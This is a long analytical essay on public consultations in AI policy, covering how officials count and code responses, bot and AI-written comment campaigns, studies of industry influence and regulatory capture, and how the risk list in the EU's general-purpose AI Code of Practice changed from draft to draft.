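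The main divide was between individuals, who were strongly concerned about AI's effects on people's lives, and all the other groups, including academia, which wrote more about the development of AI. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

The method identifies the topics people write about but not the positions they take. A company that wants fewer security rules and a researcher who wants more can both be counted under "security". The request also favoured one side, since it was for actions to sustain American AI dominance and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. The plan could therefore resemble the companies' letters even if the letters changed no one's mind.

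Other analysts worked from the same responses and treated the individuals quite differently.

| Analysis | Responses behind the main findings | Treatment of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Karakanta and colleagues | Several groups, after cleaning | A group of their own |
| IFP | 721 from organisations | Counted, then largely set aside |
| IAPP | 755 from organisations | Noted for their views on copyright |
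| Carvão and colleagues | 9,583, after discarding 485 | Merged into "civil society" |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from the submissions. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 individuals, 93% of the total, and reports that about 95% of them wrote about AI and copyright, many of them about its effect on artists. The leading topics among organisations were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property, which includes copyright. Copyright is therefore much more prominent in a count of people than in a count of organisations.

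*AI in every home*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, compares the organisations' comments with the plan. Many organisations had asked for investment in education, data centres and energy, and the plan included all three. Many also wanted it to cover copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, but it left these out. Organisations, like individuals, therefore got no answer on copyright.

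### How a response analysis gets made

Officials start by deciding which responses count. IFP judged that over 90% of the individual submissions (more than 8,300 letters) were extremely short and without substance. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), used a language model to discard comments that lacked meaningful policy input, and removed 485. Both teams had the same letters, so the difference comes from where they set the threshold for substance. By IFP's figure, up to about 900 individuals may still have written something substantial, more than the 721 organisations it concentrated on.

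Carvão and colleagues discarded a comment that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", which is short but still makes a request. When organisations asked the government to lease federal land for data centres, IFP listed it as a key theme. A rule meant to keep only substantive comments can easily exclude those that aren't professionally phrased.

Officials then sort respondents into types, and the choice of types can affect the conclusions. Carvão and colleagues instructed their model to classify every trade association as civil society, whatever industry it represented, along with large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan, Boeing and Pepsi. This put a manufacturers' lobby in the same category as a civil rights group. Comparing "industry" with "civil society" on that basis puts some business opinion on both sides, and may make civil society look friendlier to business than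 it is. Aaronson and Moreno avoided this problem by keeping trade associations separate.

Someone then codes the responses, reading each one and tagging its points with themes from a list. The list matters because different groups raise different concerns. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules of all kinds from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to label the main concern behind each claim. Economic costs accounted for 63% of industry's claims, legal questions for 67% of law firms' and safety for 39% of labour unions'. Individuals' claims were more varied, with 35% about the environment, 20% about health and 12% about fairness and rights, while another fifth fitted none of the main categories.

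If officials organise a summary under "costs" and "legal authority", comments from companies and their lawyers fill both chapters, while individuals' points appear as stray remarks, even if far more people made them. Spangher and colleagues connect this to Wagner's theory of "information capture", in which well-resourced groups gain influence by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies must address.

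Comments can also have little effect on a report because their subject is outside its scope. NTIA received many comments on copyright in 2023 but said almost nothing about the subject in its report, reasonably leaving it to two other federal offices that were already working on it. For an artist who had commented, the result was much the same as if nobody had read the comment, although NTIA says an employee read every one.

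Officials often avoid numbers when they describe how common a view was. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reports "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments" and attributes concerns to "many commenters". Individuals made up 87% of commenters, so a majority of commenters and a majority of organisations could hold opposite views, and a reader can't tell which majority NTIA meant. The report is more precise elsewhere, stating that over 90% of organisational commenters stressed data protection and privacy. That figure is based on about 175 responses and leaves out the other 1,250.

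An analyst's choice of quotations is the hardest to see, since a quoted sentence looks the same whether one person held the view or a thousand did. The analyst may also have a stake. Imbue, an AI company that had submitted its own comment, reported that 20 corporations had recommended or discussed "risk-based" regulation, that it was the only one of them opposed, and that there were good reasons to reject the approach. It quoted at length from academics who doubted that audits would build trust, and illustrated the corporate view with passages from Johnson & Johnson and the payroll company ADP in favour of self-regulation. Imbue disclosed its position and published its data, so readers can check whether the quotations are typical.

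Outsiders can't check a summary against confidential responses. Australia withheld 63 submissions, 12% of the total, which may be the ones with the most commercially sensitive information. Officials can weigh them, but nobody outside can see whether they differed from the rest. Where the data is public, outsiders can redo the count. Canada received more than 11,300 submissions on its AI strategy in October 2025, according to Digital Journal's *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?*, and published a summary. BetaKit then did its own analysis, *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, and found a divided public.

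Campaign responses are harder to summarise. An advocacy group or a company writes a template, and thousands of people send it in, perhaps with a word or two changed. The US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments in its 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, many of them from such campaigns. Counting every copy favours the campaigns with the longest mailing lists, while counting each template once gives ten thousand senders the same weight as one. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and analysed one from each group, which suits a study of arguments but hides how many people sent each one. An official summary can give each argument once, with the number of senders beside it. For the AI Action Plan, NITRD says that officials removed duplicates but does not say how many.

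### Comments from machines

Grouping near-identical letters doesn't work when a campaign's letters all differ, and software can now write thousands of different ones. Two well-documented cases of suspect responses come from outside AI policy, but the agencies involved used the same sort of web forms and inboxes as AI consultations.

In October 2023 the UK's health department consulted on smoking and youth vaping and received 118,756 responses, of which it flagged 90,835 (76%) as the work of bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) announced a study of the episode by Nason Maani and Bath's Anna Gilmore. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), none of the flagged forms contained any free text. All but two answered only three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed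 restrictions on disposable vapes.

The department excluded the flagged forms. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes press coverage reporting that 79.6% of the valid responses supported the department's plans. If officials had counted every response, support would have fallen below a fifth. A simple script is enough to tick three boxes, although some newspapers wrote of "AI bots". Maani and Gilmore could neither identify the sender nor verify the department's flagging, so the result depends on a filter that nobody outside the department has tested. A genuine campaign by vapers would also have produced brief, similar answers, though probably less uniform ones.

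In the second case, Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to discourage gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails. It usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing advocacy letters, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The regulator's executive director got an email thanking him for his "opposition", according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026).

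Staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the letters. These replies are alarming but far too few to show what share of the 20,000 was false, and the regulator drew no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people in the region to gather the messages. It is unclear whether or how the campaign used AI. In March 2026 state lawmakers called on the attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

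Pattern-matching caught the British forms because they were so alike. It would do little against 20,000 different letters under real names. The only sure test for those is to ask the people named, and most of them don't answer.

Honest use of AI to write comments can also change the consultation record. Spangher and colleagues asked five language models to comment on 558 sets of proposed federal rules and compared the results with the comments people had written. The models matched human comments fairly well in style and framing, but in most set-ups only 18–30% of their claims matched a point that a human commenter had made. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, against 30% for people, and argued about procedure four times as often as people did. Arguments from personal experience made up 6% of human claims and less than 1% of the model's.

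Most of the models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labour unions. Instructing them to write as a union advocate did not remove the gap, although unions' positions were unpopular with other human commenters too. All five are older models, so newer ones may behave differently. The test also did not give the models any details about a user's own situation, and someone who tells a chatbot about losing a job to automation will get a letter about that. The larger effect would come from people who ask for "a comment on this rule" and send the result unchanged, which would make the public look milder and more interested in procedure than it is.

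### Software that reads the comments

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, but Spangher and colleagues note that nobody has systematically evaluated this use. The best evidence on accuracy comes from researchers who have built similar tools.

Their own system used several models in sequence to extract claims from comments, link them to provisions of a rule and find the agency's replies. Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found 95% correct. On the 2017 internet proceeding, the system recovered 88% of about 1,200 links between comments and official replies that an earlier researcher had traced from the agency's citations. It was less accurate on harder judgements. When it decided that an agency had taken wording directly from a comment, human reviewers agreed 80% of the time.

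When a tool sorts respondents into groups, a 5% error rate does little harm to the count of a large group but may distort the count of a small one. If a tool mislabelled 5% of the 241 individuals in NTIA's open-weights consultation as firms, it would add about 12 false entries to the 30 real firms.

Average accuracy also hides variation between subjects. One component of the system scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and below 0.1 at six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. The researchers had very few true matches to test it on at those six, and a stronger model checked its output afterwards. Still, an agency that adopted such a tool because of its average score could find that it barely worked on the comments the agency receives.

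Researchers often test one model against another, which is cheaper than hiring people. Carvão and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and found that the models agreed on the type of institution in about 99% of cases and on its general outlook on AI in about 85%. They chose Gemini because it cost less, and added a human review. The 99% is less impressive because individuals, who all belonged in "civil society", made up 93% of the submissions, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right at least 93% of the time. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

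Some comments never reach the classifier. Only about 71% of the comments in DOCKET were extracted in usable form, because some government records were unreachable and software could not read some of the PDFs. The share varied by agency and was lowest at NIST, at 43%.

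## Whose comments change rules, and when is that capture?

A response analysis can give a fair account of who asked for what without showing whether the requests changed anything. To find out, researchers compare the requests with the final rule. Most of this work covers American regulations and EU legislation on subjects other than AI, but the methods and their problems apply to AI rules too.

### Counting requests and changes

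Researchers read each comment, list its requests, such as a later deadline, a higher threshold or an extra reporting duty, and note what kind of sender made them. They then compare the draft with the final text, mark each request as adopted or refused, and calculate what share of each group's requests was adopted.

Suppose firms make 100 requests about a draft, civil society groups make 40, and the regulator adopts 20% of each. The regulator has treated the two groups equally, but firms get 20 changes and civil society gets 8, so firms asked for 71% of the adopted changes. A regulator defending itself would quote the equal adoption rates, a campaigner would quote the totals, and both would be right. The rates measure how the regulator treats the requests it receives, while the totals also reflect how many requests each group had the staff to write.

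Neither figure accounts for the size of a change. One request may correct a definition and another may remove a whole duty. Adoption rates also make groups that ask for more look less successful. If the firms added 50 hopeless demands to their list, their rate would fall to 13%, but they would still get their 20 changes. When two groups ask for the same change, the coder credits both. A firm that already likes the draft has little to ask for, so its success isn't counted.

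### Why a matching change is weak evidence

A change that matches a request may still have another cause, such as a court, a minister or a plan that officials already had.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used a language model to split the proposed rules into single obligations, such as one deadline or one threshold. They then matched 70,075 comments to the obligations and checked what happened to each one in the final rule. The method produced usable results for 29 of the rulemakings, which contained 12,243 proposed obligations.

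The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Commenters addressed only 684 obligations, while the EPA revised about 6,300. Even if it revised all 684, the researchers found no comment on almost nine in ten of the obligations it revised. Within a single rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 68% of the obligations that drew at least one supporter and 62% of those that drew at least one opponent.

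These figures may understate the effect of comments. Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments in the files they chose, because many were form letters or consisted only of an attachment, as comments from organisations often do. They recovered the text of 1,634 attachments from a sample. They don't know how many relevant comments their matching software missed.

Comparing drafts can also give misleading results. Fan and Yao first used software to judge, from similarity of wording, whether the EPA had only edited an obligation or had changed its substance. Among the most discussed obligations, the software classed 58 as "edited". When the two researchers read the same obligations without seeing the software's answers, they classed only 15 that way. Changing one number in a sentence can change what a company has to do while leaving the wording nearly identical. Anyone who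 uses a similarity tool to compare successive drafts of an AI code will have the same problem.

A regulator may cite a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that citing a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court.

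Comparisons of drafts can also miss influence. If a company talks officials out of a measure before they publish anything, no later comparison will show it. The first workshop for model providers on the EU's Code came before the first draft, so any effect it had is already in the text researchers would start from.

### What the American studies found

Early American studies found little sign that business had more influence than others. But Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business comments influenced the content of final rules. Business also had more influence where it made up a larger share of the commenters. In the Australian and American AI consultations, businesses made up nearly half of the organisations.

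In a separate analysis, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments. She found that attention from Congress constrained the groups' influence, while attention from the President did not.

The largest study, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024), covers rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which re-regulated American finance after the 2008 crisis. It links 264,709 comments to over 6,000 organisations and adds data on each organisation's wealth. The paper is a working draft, so its figures may still change.

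About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions, which are non-profit, and 0.2% of other non-profits. The non-profits that commented, which might balance the banks, were also wealthier than the rest, with average assets of about $98 million compared with $9 million for those that did not comment.

Among organisations that did comment, wealthier companies had more success. Carpenter and colleagues measured success by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Technical and legal skill explained much of the advantage, while campaign donations and spending on lobbying Congress explained little. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of these shared words.

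Love's results show a weakness in this measure, because much of the shared text was in the preamble, the part of a final rule where an agency explains itself and answers its critics. Quoting a bank's argument to reject it would still raise the bank's score. Carpenter and colleagues therefore have good evidence that regulators paid more attention to wealthier companies, but weaker evidence that regulators gave them what they asked for. Earlier studies of single financial agencies had mixed results. Ban and You found in 2019 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was more likely to name organisations that spent more on lobbying, while Rashin found in 2020 that a commenter's resources did not predict whether the same agency changed its policy.

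Treating industry as a single category can also hide disputes between companies and differences in their access to regulators. The Dodd-Frank rule capping debit card fees exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets, but small banks feared that the cap would become the market norm. Their trade body asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates for exempt banks, but the Fed did not. Fed officials had held individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but with no small banks. In AI, a single industry category would combine the largest model developers with the small companies that build on their models.

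### Where business loses

In the best-known comparison from the European Union, business did worse than citizen groups. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Interviews with the Commission officials responsible identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions taken by outside groups, 651 of them from business. For each issue, the officials placed every group, the final law and the "reversion point", meaning what would apply if no new law passed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

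A group's success is its distance from the reversion point minus its distance from the outcome:

success = |x − r| − |x − o|

Here *x* is what the group wanted, *r* is the reversion point and *o* is the outcome. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers opposed tighter limits, which put them at 0, the same as the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100, and the final law was at 75. The manufacturers' score was 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups' was 100 − 25 = 75.

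If a win means gaining more than five points, citizen groups won 65% of the time and lost 12%, while business won 39% and lost 44%. Average scores varied a great deal with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −2 | 25 |
| High conflict between groups | −9 | 28 |
| Low conflict between groups | 10 | 16 |
| Parliament votes on the law as an equal of the Council | −3 | 31 |
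| Parliament only gives an opinion | 24 | 14 |

Which side appears to have won depends heavily on the reversion point, meaning the rules that would apply if no new ones were adopted. The typical business position was closer to the final law than the typical citizen-group position was, so business did better by distance alone. Citizen groups did better when the outcome was compared with the reversion point, because most of the proposals added regulation that business had not wanted, so any new law counted as a loss for business. The same method would need a different reversion point for the Code, because without a code the Commission could have written common rules itself. A mild code would therefore count as a success for providers if the Commission's own rules would have been stricter, but nobody can know whether they would have been.

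The last row is the most relevant to AI consultations. Business did best where a small circle of officials decided and Parliament had no vote. Parliament also does not vote on the text of a data protection authority's guidance, a code of practice or a technical standard. On this evidence, firms should do better on these texts than on legislation, although Dür and colleagues did not study them. But the fierce conflict over the Code should have worked against firms.

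Dür and colleagues note that they measured success, not influence, since a group can get what it wants by luck. Because they started from the Commission's proposals, they could not see issues that business had kept off the agenda. Two other studies of EU lobbying, by Mahoney in 2008 and Klüver in 2013, found that the type of group made no difference to success. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, the same three researchers conclude that business is no more influential than other interests.

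*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, makes a first attempt to study this for AI by comparing responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the final AI Act. Respondents' beliefs did not divide neatly into industry and civil society. A belief's influence seemed to depend on whether it could become an enforceable duty. Proposals about oversight and administrative responsibility showed up in the Act more than broad ethical claims or appeals to innovation did. Lake calls this "institutional filtering" and prefers it to lobbying as an explanation. The thesis compares only the consultation and the final law, so it doesn't show what happened in between.

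### What counts as capture

Even a proven business advantage may not be capture. The economist George Stigler began the modern theory in 1971, arguing that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. In his model, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep newcomers out. Later writers stretched the idea. A 2006 review by Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes capture as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that standard, publishers captured the ICO when their evidence on licensing changed its view of web scraping.

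Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a much higher bar in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited. Under their standard, anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could dispute and disprove.
2. Show that the policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

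The standard covers firms that weaken rules as well as those that, as Stigler described, use strict rules against rivals. This matters for AI because people who warn of capture often want opposite things. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI invite capture because they depend on dominant companies for expertise. Others fear that the companies will use this dependence to prevent regulation.

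Wendy Wagner's theory of "information capture" describes influence that needs no bribe or threat. Comments are so long and technical that officials spend their time processing them and other people cannot follow the argument. American law encourages this, because an agency that ignores a substantive comment may lose in court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests sent enormous comments, apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly sent mass letters with little new information.

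Lake's filtering and Wagner's theory predict much the same result, that technical and legal language survives into the rule, but they differ over the cause. If any group could write that way, the result would only show what legal drafting requires. Carpenter and colleagues found that wealthier companies use more of this language, which favours Wagner, but their measure can't show whether officials lost sight of the public interest as a result.

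"Cultural capture", a term from James Kwak's work on financial regulation, means that officials come to share the industry's outlook because they belong to the same circles or admire its leaders. This may be the hardest kind to prove. No single comment or meeting causes it, and the officials would sincerely deny it. The third step of the strict standard also requires that the industry intended the capture, and it may not have.

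### What experts say about AI companies

Little of this theory had reached AI policy when Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), studied how AI companies influence American regulation. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The interviewees included some experts from Britain and the EU, but the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The last column of this table is an inference about consultations and does not come from their study.

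| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it | Would published comments reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: framing the problem and the likely remedies | 15 | Rarely, since it mostly comes before the draft |
| Advocacy: private meetings, dinners, events | 13 | No |
| Academic capture: funding research and researchers | 10 | Only if a comment cites the research and its funding |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | Only as a gap |
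| Cultural capture through status | 7 | No |
| Media capture | 7 | No |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | No |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Partly, through missed deadlines |
| Information overload | 1 | Yes |

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, citing the comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The channels of industry influence that came up most often all work largely outside the comment process. One expert said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Others described companies publishing their own safety policies, which then become the model for regulation. A regulator could therefore treat every comment fairly and still be working from a draft that industry had shaped.

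Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed Stigler's worry, that companies would use rules against competitors. One said that barriers to entry hardly matter when it already takes a billion dollars to train a model. But another thought that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force rivals to catch up. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time.

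The interviews also show that the first step of the strict standard is difficult. Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees also named innovation, legal certainty and community empowerment, and these goals can conflict. People who agree on every fact about a consultation can still disagree about whether the result is capture, because they have different ideas of the public interest.

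Interviews are the best way to learn about private meetings, which leave no public record, but they cannot show how often something happens or whether it works. Wei and colleagues gave their interviewees a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant, so the counts partly reflect which channels people recognised in the list. They interviewed no company staff, which probably made the others more candid but gave the companies no chance to respond to the accusations. The interviews also predate the drafting of the Code and the change of American administration in 2025.

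### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, "elusion of law", and influence on knowledge and public debate. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and elusion of law, which covers companies that disregard or stretch the rules on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument used to justify the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

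The results differed sharply between the two sources of articles. Twenty-five articles were picked at random from those the researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act.

| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
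| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting a revolving door between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was 13 times as common in articles picked by people interested in capture as in the Reuters sample. Birhane and colleagues added that sample because they expected a difference of this kind. Because of this difference, the total of 249 depends as much on the mix of articles as on the companies. Reuters may also underreport lobbying, because routine meetings with officials are not news.

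Two people coded every article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. For example, one coder marked a partnership between Mistral, a French AI developer, and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of government, but the other did not, so they removed the label. Because the coders disagreed so often at first, another team using the same list could well reach a different total.

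Some of the 27 mechanisms are not capture in the strict sense. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, defies regulation without necessarily influencing it. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected any rule. The list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for, including conduct that no consultation would record, such as officials owning shares in the companies they regulate.

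### Applying the strict standard to AI consultations

The three kinds of institution compared so far produce different answers.

| Step | Data protection authorities | EU AI Office and the Code | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yardstick for the public interest | Existing data protection law | The AI Act's duties for providers | The Act's protection of health, safety and rights |
| Movement towards industry | The ICO's clearest changes went the other way | On datasets, yes; on some other points, no | Not shown in EN 18286 |
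| Industry action that caused it | No such movement to explain | Firms asked for the cut; the chairs' reasons are not public | Firms pushed an international text and lost |

The ICO's 2024 consultation does not meet the second step of the test for capture, because the ICO ended up asking more of developers than before. Publishers and other creative businesses, which also have commercial interests, influenced the regulator most. If the new law tilts the ICO towards innovation, Parliament made that choice, so anyone alleging capture would have to look at how the bill passed. CNIL is harder to judge because it kept the contributions it received confidential and published only summaries.

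The Code comes closest to meeting the standard for capture. Google and Microsoft lobbied against the measure on third-party datasets and the drafters dropped it, which is good evidence of intent and action. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the final Code with. It moved towards industry from the second draft, but it may only have dropped something that the AI Act never required, as the companies had argued all along. Over the same months the drafters tightened the measure on infringing output, which suggests they were not giving companies whatever they wanted.

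A better test would use a point on which the Act is explicit, as the complaint to the European Ombudsman about energy records did. If the complaint is right, the text moved away from a standard that nobody disputes. But the survey responses were confidential, so the third step remains open. Because the Office keeps them secret, outsiders can't establish that the companies captured the process, and the Office can't clear itself.

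At JTC 21 there is strong evidence that large companies intended to shape the rules, but the Commission refused the international standard they had pushed for. Wei and colleagues define capture as a bad outcome that industry influence brings about, so a failed attempt doesn't qualify. Delay is the more serious suspicion. The one expert who mentioned procedural obstruction to Wei and colleagues suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. Some insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory the same, but both accounts are anonymous and neither identifies a particular company's decision to delay. Most of the text needed for the second step is not yet final.

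The strict standard will miss some real capture because it needs evidence about motives and causes that companies and regulators seldom publish. Dal Bó's definition is too broad and covers almost every successful comment. Failing the strict test should therefore count as stronger evidence against capture where the record is open, as it largely was at the ICO, than where it is closed.

### Do firms simply send better evidence?

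Regulators and companies often reply that firms get more changes because their comments are better. This is a serious argument, since regulators are supposed to follow evidence. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Anyone with the comments and both drafts could check whose comments changed the rules. If a regulator adopted 28 of firms' 100 requests and 7 of civil society's 40, the adoption rates would be 28% and 17.5%. The next step would be to sort the requests by whether the sender supplied evidence.

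| | Firms | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with evidence | 24 of 60 adopted (40%) | 4 of 10 adopted (40%) |
| Requests without evidence | 4 of 40 adopted (10%) | 3 of 30 adopted (10%) |
| All requests | 28 of 100 (28%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

In this made-up case the reply succeeds because evidence explains the whole gap. It would fail if the regulator had adopted a quarter of the firms' unsupported requests and a tenth of other commenters'.

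Real data give it mixed support. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that, in comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as firms did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the firms' rate, so some of the industry's evidence comes from its associations rather than from individual firms. When firms cited their own organisation's research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. In the EU study by Dür and colleagues, Commission officials gave business and citizen groups the same median rating for technical knowledge, "high".

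Citations cannot measure what only firms know. The ICO's consultation comes closest to a direct test of this. The regulator asked developers for evidence that only they had, and got little it could verify.

Better evidence would not end the argument about fairness. Carpenter and colleagues found that wealth buys technical skill and that skilled comments get more attention. A regulator that follows the best-documented case may be doing its job properly, without anyone intending to divert it from the public interest, but it will still tend to side with whoever can pay for the documents.

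## Do frontier-risk concerns reach the rules?

The Code is the best test of whether frontier-risk concerns survive a consultation. Data protection law hardly covers them, the Commission did not ask the standards bodies to cover general-purpose models, and the executive order behind NIST AI 800-1 is no longer in force. The Code's chairs had to write rules on systemic risk, and outsiders saw three drafts before the final text. The list of risks that providers must assess and the duty to let outsiders test a model are both easy to follow from draft to draft.

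### The list of risks, draft by draft

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act left it to the Code to identify which risks fit this definition.

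In the table, "required" means that every provider of a model with systemic risk must treat the item as a systemic risk and assess it.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
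| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Required | Required, more narrowly | Required | Required |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required, more narrowly | Optional list | Not named as required; falls under fundamental rights |
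| Privacy infringements | Providers may add them | Providers must consider them | Optional list | Not named as required; falls under fundamental rights |

Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control stayed on the list of risks throughout the drafting. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote an example company safety framework based mainly on the third draft. It covers those three risks and harmful manipulation, the same four risks that the final Code names.

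Automated AI research is the only frontier risk that lost its own entry between the first and second drafts. The first draft listed it separately because it could speed up AI development and make the results unpredictable. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made it an example under loss of human oversight. Providers then had to consider it as one way of losing control of a model, which is a narrower question than whether research is moving too fast for anyone to check.

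The chairs also explained in the second draft how they had chosen the risks on the list. They started from the Act's definition and gave weight to harms that develop quickly, spread from one system to another, cannot be reversed, or let a few people do great damage. They then considered whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a provider could assess it at the level of the model, and whether existing work had shown that such an assessment was possible.

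Those practical considerations favour risks that AI companies already test for. A company that measures whether its model helps with cyberattacks has shown that such an assessment is possible, while there is no agreed way to measure a model's effect on democracy. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies' own safety policies becoming the template for regulation, and this is a plausible way for that to happen. The effect isn't sinister in itself, since a duty to assess something nobody can measure would produce paperwork. But it gives the companies some influence over the list before they submit any comments.

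### How discrimination lost its place

The first list included large-scale illegal discrimination, with a one-line description. In the second draft, the chairs added examples, such as models widely used in high-stakes automated decision systems. They also limited the entry to a model's own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, had asked for the opposite in its comments on the first draft. It wanted a broader description without the "large-scale" qualifier, citing evidence of serious and possibly intractable bias in current models and the likelihood that organisations would build these models into many kinds of decision.

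Google and Microsoft then asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the two companies' confidential papers to member states and found that they made the request in identical words. It concludes that the competitors coordinated on small details of the text, though a shared trade association or adviser could also have supplied the sentence. In either case, an official who counted the papers as two independent objections would have overstated the opposition.

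In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list headed "other types of risk for potential consideration". A provider had to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said the providers would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen to express "great concern".

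The timing and the exact match between request and change are better evidence of influence than most consultations provide. The chairs had listed discrimination in December, under selection criteria that already included the link to high-impact capabilities, so the criteria alone cannot explain why it was gone in March. However, the chairs may have changed their reading of the Act for legal reasons. The AI Office had noted in the second draft that systemic risk needed a uniform interpretation across all providers, and that the lists might belong in its own guidelines. Its lawyers could have pressed for a stricter reading even without Google's request.

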